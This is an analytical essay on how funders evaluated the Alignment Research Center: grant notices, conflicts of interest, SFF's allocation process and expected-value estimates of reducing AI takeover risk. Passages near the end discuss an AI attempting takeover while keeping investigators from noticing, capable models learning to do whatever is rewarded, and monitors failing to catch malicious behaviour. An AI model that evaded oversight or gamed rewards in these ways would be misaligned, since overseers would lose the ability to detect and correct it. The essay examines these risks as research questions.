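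A person with a conflict of interest usually takes no part in the decision. ARC was strict about conflicts in the ELK contest, where it gave Karnofsky no prize because he sat on its board. Its board members are now Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. Shlegeris and Hoskin aren't on ARC's staff, so they could decide on a grant without Christiano. ARC's public description of its governance lists the board and officers but doesn't explain how they handle conflicts of interest.

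## How funders judged progress

ARC's earlier funders have published very little about how they judged its research. Open Philanthropy's notice for its $1.25 million grant describes ARC's mission in a single sentence. Neither that notice nor Open Philanthropy's March 2022 notice sets a milestone or names the staff member who investigated the grant.

Open Philanthropy had once explained a grant for theory at much greater length. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose mathematical work on AI was also hard for outsiders to assess. It arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best, and made the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. A year later it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that the first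 grant wasn't larger because staff weren't convinced that MIRI's approach was better than other AI safety research and had struggled to judge its technical quality.

Open Philanthropy could give a theory group more money even after publishing its doubts. MIRI's two grants totaled almost three times what the foundation gave ARC.

Long explanations seem to have been unusual even then. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote about its $30 million grant to OpenAI "largely because of its size and unusual structure," and ARC's grants were neither large nor unusual, so the short notices don't show that the staff had little to say about ARC. But they give less detail than even the short notice for a $100,000 grant to the research group AI Impacts, in which Open Philanthropy named the investigator, Daniel Dewey, and said he had reviewed the text.

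The most detailed reasoning from any of ARC's funders concerns the retreat for winners of the ELK contest. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the winners were unusually likely to be able to contribute to alignment, and that retreats where people meet professional researchers had a good record of drawing them into the field. These are reasons to invest in the winners, but they have no bearing on whether anyone could solve ELK or whether ARC was making progress. The amount is unclear because the fund's report gives it as $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in another.

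Karnofsky praised ARC's method in his post about the contest, but he wrote as an entrant and didn't present the praise as Open Philanthropy's reason for a grant.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated applications for SFF in three rounds, published a guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025). He gave ARC his highest confidence rating and called it "a safe bet" for people who want to fund alignment research but have no particular team in mind. He cited ARC's long record of good work and Christiano's continued enthusiasm as of 2024, but no particular result. Christiano, ARC's founder, had been away from it since April 2024, so his enthusiasm was weak evidence by the time the guide came out.

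Mowshowitz said he had too little time to investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb for his ratings. He urged anyone considering a large gift to do their own research. In his entry on Timaeus, he admitted that he isn't very good at evaluating papers directly.

### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF's evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for an applicant. They choose a value for the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. They discuss the applications and revise their figures. A computer then simulates how each evaluator would divide various amounts of money, giving each dollar to the applicant that evaluator thinks it would help most.

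Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar for group A is worth 10 points, and that the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000. The first dollar for group B is worth 6 points, but the value doesn't reach zero until $1 million. With $640,000 to spend, the evaluator would give $140,000 to A and $500,000 to B, because at that point another dollar would be worth 3 points to either. Group B gets more than three times as much, even though the evaluator would have given A the first dollar.

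Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to rely on each evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set up SFF largely so that others would make the funding decisions and he wouldn't have to wonder whether the people he talked to were trying to raise money. An SFF grant therefore doesn't entirely reflect Tallinn's own judgment of a group, although in 2024 he could make final adjustments.

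That year's round had twelve evaluators. Six worked on the main track, three on a track about fairness and three on one about freedom. SFF also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists these recommendations for ARC and three other groups:

| Group | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Averaged evaluator | Total |
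|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $142,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $38,000 | $197,000 |
| METR | $166,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $36,000 | $204,000 |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $343,000 |
| MIRI | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $54,000 |

ARC's four amounts add up to $196,000, and the extra $1,000 comes from rounding. ARC had apparently received $50,000 of the total as a Speculation Grant, which SFF pays before the main evaluation. Such a grant also guaranteed that all three tracks could consider the application.

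The table does not rank the groups by quality. The fairness evaluators gave these four groups nothing, probably because they preferred applications closer to their theme. The main track gave Timaeus more than the other three. The averaged evaluator gave Timaeus nothing, most likely because the main track had already covered most of what it could use.

Mowshowitz was one of the three freedom evaluators, who together recommended only $16,000 for ARC, yet a year later he gave it his top rating. The two judgments are consistent if he thought ARC was good but other applicants needed the money more. Other evaluators may also have recommended less because ARC had savings. The $197,000 is evidence only that some evaluators thought ARC could use more money than it had, and that about 1% of the round's $19 million was worth spending there.

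Mowshowitz also thinks funders shouldn't consider only what the next dollar would do. By that measure, groups that protect their most important work from a shortage of money look less deserving than groups that leave it at risk. He would give people who have done exceptional work more freedom and stop making them justify themselves every year. ARC would benefit from both changes, but the second would apply only if its past work was exceptional, and SFF hasn't published its evaluators' opinions of that work.

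### What could take the place of milestones

Without milestones, a funder could start with the founder's record. Open Philanthropy had known Christiano for years. Its *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group, University of California* (2015) records a conversation with him from its early investigation of AI risk, and by 2016 he was one of its four technical advisers, according to MIRI (2016). His best-known contribution, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was a training method that people could test on real models. It showed that he could find useful ideas, but it was weaker evidence that he could solve a problem like ELK on paper.

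His record was a good guide to whether ARC would attract capable people, including the team that became METR, but it hasn't yet been a good guide to whether the theory would work. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, its chair praised his work as rigorous and focused on the hardest questions. His reputation has held up well despite ARC's mixed results, so funders can't learn much about those results from it.

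Funders could also ask other researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund did this when it paid $100,000 toward the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning for AI alignment. The fund manager, Oliver Habryka, had read little of the central theory and couldn't find anyone to explain it in fairly simple terms. He relied on good references and on the understanding Kosoy showed in other discussions.

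References for ARC would have depended heavily on whom a funder asked. Matolcsi, for example, was far more pessimistic about the plan than his colleagues. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, argued that very little research both addressed the core difficulties and had a plan that might work within five years. Its survey of that research began with ARC. These critics could show a funder real weaknesses, but their judgments could quickly become outdated as ARC's plan changed.

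Habryka applied a more demanding test to another researcher, Alexander Turner. He had often expected Turner's research directions to be fruitless, but thought Turner had found more in them than he expected. He considered it especially important to reward work that proved him partly wrong. A funder could apply the same test to ARC by writing down what it expects ARC to find in the next year, but none of ARC's funders has published such a prediction.

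ARC has been unusually willing to report its own failures, from the ELK proposals to the 2024 comparison in which importance sampling beat its method. These reports are good evidence of honesty, and outsiders can check many of them. But each showed only that a particular idea had failed, and ARC could move on to another. Until 2026, it gave funders no date by which it expected to know whether the whole approach had failed. Its general reports of progress are harder to use. One researcher wrote on the Alignment Research Center blog that ARC's theory had advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since they first interned there in 2022. The results on random networks make this believable, but the claim compares ARC only with its own past.

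Prizes let a funder see whether outsiders can easily do better. Nobody solved the matrix completion problems, which supports ARC's view that they are hard. In the first scored phase of the white-box challenge, entrants who used sampling did best. A funder can learn more from either result than from ARC's opinion of its own methods. But because ARC chose the problems, the prizes don't test whether they are worth solving. The ELK contest may have been most valuable for finding people such as Hilton.

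Small tasks with a numerical score are the best substitute so far, but someone still has to judge whether a score means what it seems to. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, someone who had worked on the white-box challenge claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights. The commenter's AI-written summary gave an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampling figure. This is suspicious because sampling has some error, so a separate calculation wouldn't normally match it to six digits. The method may have used the same inputs as the sampling. The summary also doesn't compare how much computation the two methods needed, which is the point of ARC's test. The code was private, although the commenter offered to show it to ARC. A funder who saw only the number might have thought that an outsider had passed the test.

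### Open Philanthropy's ties to ARC

Open Philanthropy's Cotra co-wrote the ELK report in December 2021, and Karnofsky was on ARC's board by early 2022. The foundation then made its two grants in March and November 2022.

ARC's tax return for 2022, which Intellispect reproduces, lists Karnofsky as secretary and treasurer, unpaid and working an hour a week. The other two board members were Christiano and a Daniel Dewey, presumably the one who had investigated the grant to AI Impacts. If so, two of the three had worked for Open Philanthropy, though Dewey may have left by then. According to Cause IQ, the return for 2023 lists Karnofsky as a past treasurer and Kyle Scott as treasurer, so Karnofsky apparently gave up that post during the year.

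None of this was secret, but Open Philanthropy's grant notices mention neither Cotra nor Karnofsky, and no known public record shows whether they took part in the decisions or stepped aside. By contrast, Bergal disclosed in her notes for the Long-Term Future Fund that she worked at Open Philanthropy. The foundation also supplied about 45% of that fund's money in 2022, so the fund's support for ARC wasn't fully independent of Open Philanthropy.

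Under Open Philanthropy's written conflict-of-interest policy, staff who investigate grants must disclose close friends, former employers, mentors and other relevant ties, and update their disclosures at least once a year. The legal team then lists the conflicts that require further steps. The policy would allow the foundation to handle a case like ARC's privately, and the foundation may have done so.

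One worry is favoritism, since people tend to think well of projects they or their colleagues have helped with. Another is that nobody asks hard questions. Cotra had helped ARC describe the problem it was trying to solve, so she would have been badly placed to judge whether it was the right problem. As a board member, Karnofsky had a duty to look after ARC's interests while also helping to lead the foundation funding it.

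The usual reply is that hardly anyone else could have judged the work, and the history of the MIRI grant supports this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI partly by relying on its technical advisers, who included Christiano. Six years later, Christiano, whom it might have asked about a theory group, was the applicant. Cotra would have understood ELK far better than most program officers. A board member can also monitor how a grantee is run. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gave Karnofsky a board seat so that he could help oversee its safety and governance work. He may have played a similar role at ARC, although the foundation hasn't described it that way.

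This is a good reason for people close to ARC to give advice, but not for them to make the decision. Open Philanthropy could have asked Cotra and Karnofsky what they knew, left the decision to someone else, and described the arrangement in a sentence of the notice.

The size of Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC doesn't look like favoritism, since SFF's evaluators recommended more for ARC in one 2022 round than Open Philanthropy is known to have given it in total. SFF's process was separate, but its evaluators belonged to the same small field and may have heard the same opinions about Christiano. Weak scrutiny by Open Philanthropy is harder to rule out because it hasn't published its assessment.

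### What a funder would have to believe

Christiano has given the only known public estimate of how much good ARC's work might do. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Christiano doesn't show how he got from one number to the other, but a funder can work backward. If success removed the entire 20% takeover risk and only ARC could achieve it, a 10% chance of success would be worth 2 percentage points. Christiano's figure is a fifth of that. Leaving aside the smaller benefits, to accept that figure a funder has to believe that success would remove about a fifth of the risk, after allowing for the chance that somebody else would have done the same work in time. For instance, success might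 halve the risk, with a 60% chance that others would have succeeded without ARC.

The result changes a lot if a funder is more skeptical about any of the three inputs:

| Funder's view | Chance of success | Share of risk removed thanks to ARC | Takeover risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Christiano's | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |
| The plan will probably fail | 1% | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
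| Success wouldn't help much | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Takeover is unlikely | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.02 |
| All three doubts | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.0005 |

Suppose the work costs $15 million over three years, an annual rate a little over twice what ARC spent on theory in 2024. If a takeover killed everyone, which it might not, reducing the risk by 0.4 points would save 32 million lives on average, at about 50 cents each. Even the last row works out at less than $400 a life. Almost any project that might slightly reduce such a large risk looks cheap by this measure, including many that will achieve nothing. So the calculation doesn't help a funder much without a comparison between ARC and other work on the same risk.

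All three inputs are opinions. Christiano's 10% is close to Xu's one in seven from 2023 and to the 10 to 20% that Matolcsi's colleagues usually gave. These people weren't all estimating exactly the same outcome, but the estimates hardly changed in those years even though ARC changed its plan considerably. The estimates may reflect a general feeling that the project is unlikely to succeed but worth trying, more than an assessment of its individual steps.

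Readers of *Returning to ARC* raised doubts about what success would achieve. One argued that whether an AI is aligned depends on what people want and on the situation, so even a complete explanation of its calculations wouldn't show which of them to penalize. Christiano partly answered this in replies to other readers. He said ARC's method would never show that a model is "trying" to take over, but people could use it to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins. He acknowledged that this fails if the AI can keep investigators from noticing anything, and that ARC hasn't finished the philosophical work needed to handle such cases.

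Another reader pointed out that a compact explanation of how an AI performs difficult tasks might help companies build more efficient AI. That could increase the risk, and it's unclear whether Christiano subtracted anything for it.

The estimate also covers all of ARC's work over the next few years, but a funder deciding on one grant needs to know what ARC would do without that grant. This is close to what SFF asks its evaluators. If other donors would provide the money instead, the grant might have almost no effect, even if Christiano is right about everything else.

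### Experiments as the alternative

The best argument for funding experiments is that a takeover could happen because companies apply workable safety methods badly, a possibility Christiano acknowledged when he returned to ARC. Suppose half of the 20% risk comes from such cases. Experimental work that removed 4% of that half would reduce the total by 0.4 points, as much as Christiano expects from ARC. A funder who chooses ARC must therefore believe that the same money would reduce the risk by less than 0.4 points elsewhere. Experiments on current models also tend to give results sooner, so the funder could stop funding a bad idea earlier.

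*Returning to ARC* argues for putting a little alignment research into fundamentally new methods, not for moving the whole field into theory. Christiano thinks most of the research should go toward a scientific understanding of AI systems, with some effort reserved for new methods because the existing ones may all fail at once. Some researchers try to adjust training so that models behave well in new situations, but very capable models might learn to do whatever is rewarded, however developers set up the training. Others build monitoring and controls, which may stop working when people can't recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. Better detection would help, but developers still might not know how to fix the problem.

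ARC's plan could also fail, but probably for other reasons. If a funder already supports many experimental projects that share these weaknesses, a first theory project might reduce the risk more than another experiment would. Christiano adds that if every safety project of ARC's size were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. For example, 50 projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would cut it from 20% to about 7%. This assumes that the projects would succeed or fail fairly independently, which Christiano doubts is true of much existing research.

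One commenter, by contrast, thought no current method had a real chance of working on much more capable AI. A funder who agreed would estimate a much higher chance than Christiano's 20 to 30% that existing methods break down, and would have more reason to support ARC or something like it.

Funders have other options besides ARC. Christiano considers the most ambitious interpretability research quite similar to ARC's and thinks a funder should analyze it in the same way, though he expects ARC's approach to be significantly more likely to work. Another option is Resolution, a new organization that combines automated alignment research with theory and argues that this requires a large staff and a lot of computing power. According to *Open Thread 445*, Resolution recently raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than 100 times what the foundation is known to have given ARC. Christiano's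 estimate doesn't show whether an extra million dollars would do more good at ARC or at Resolution.
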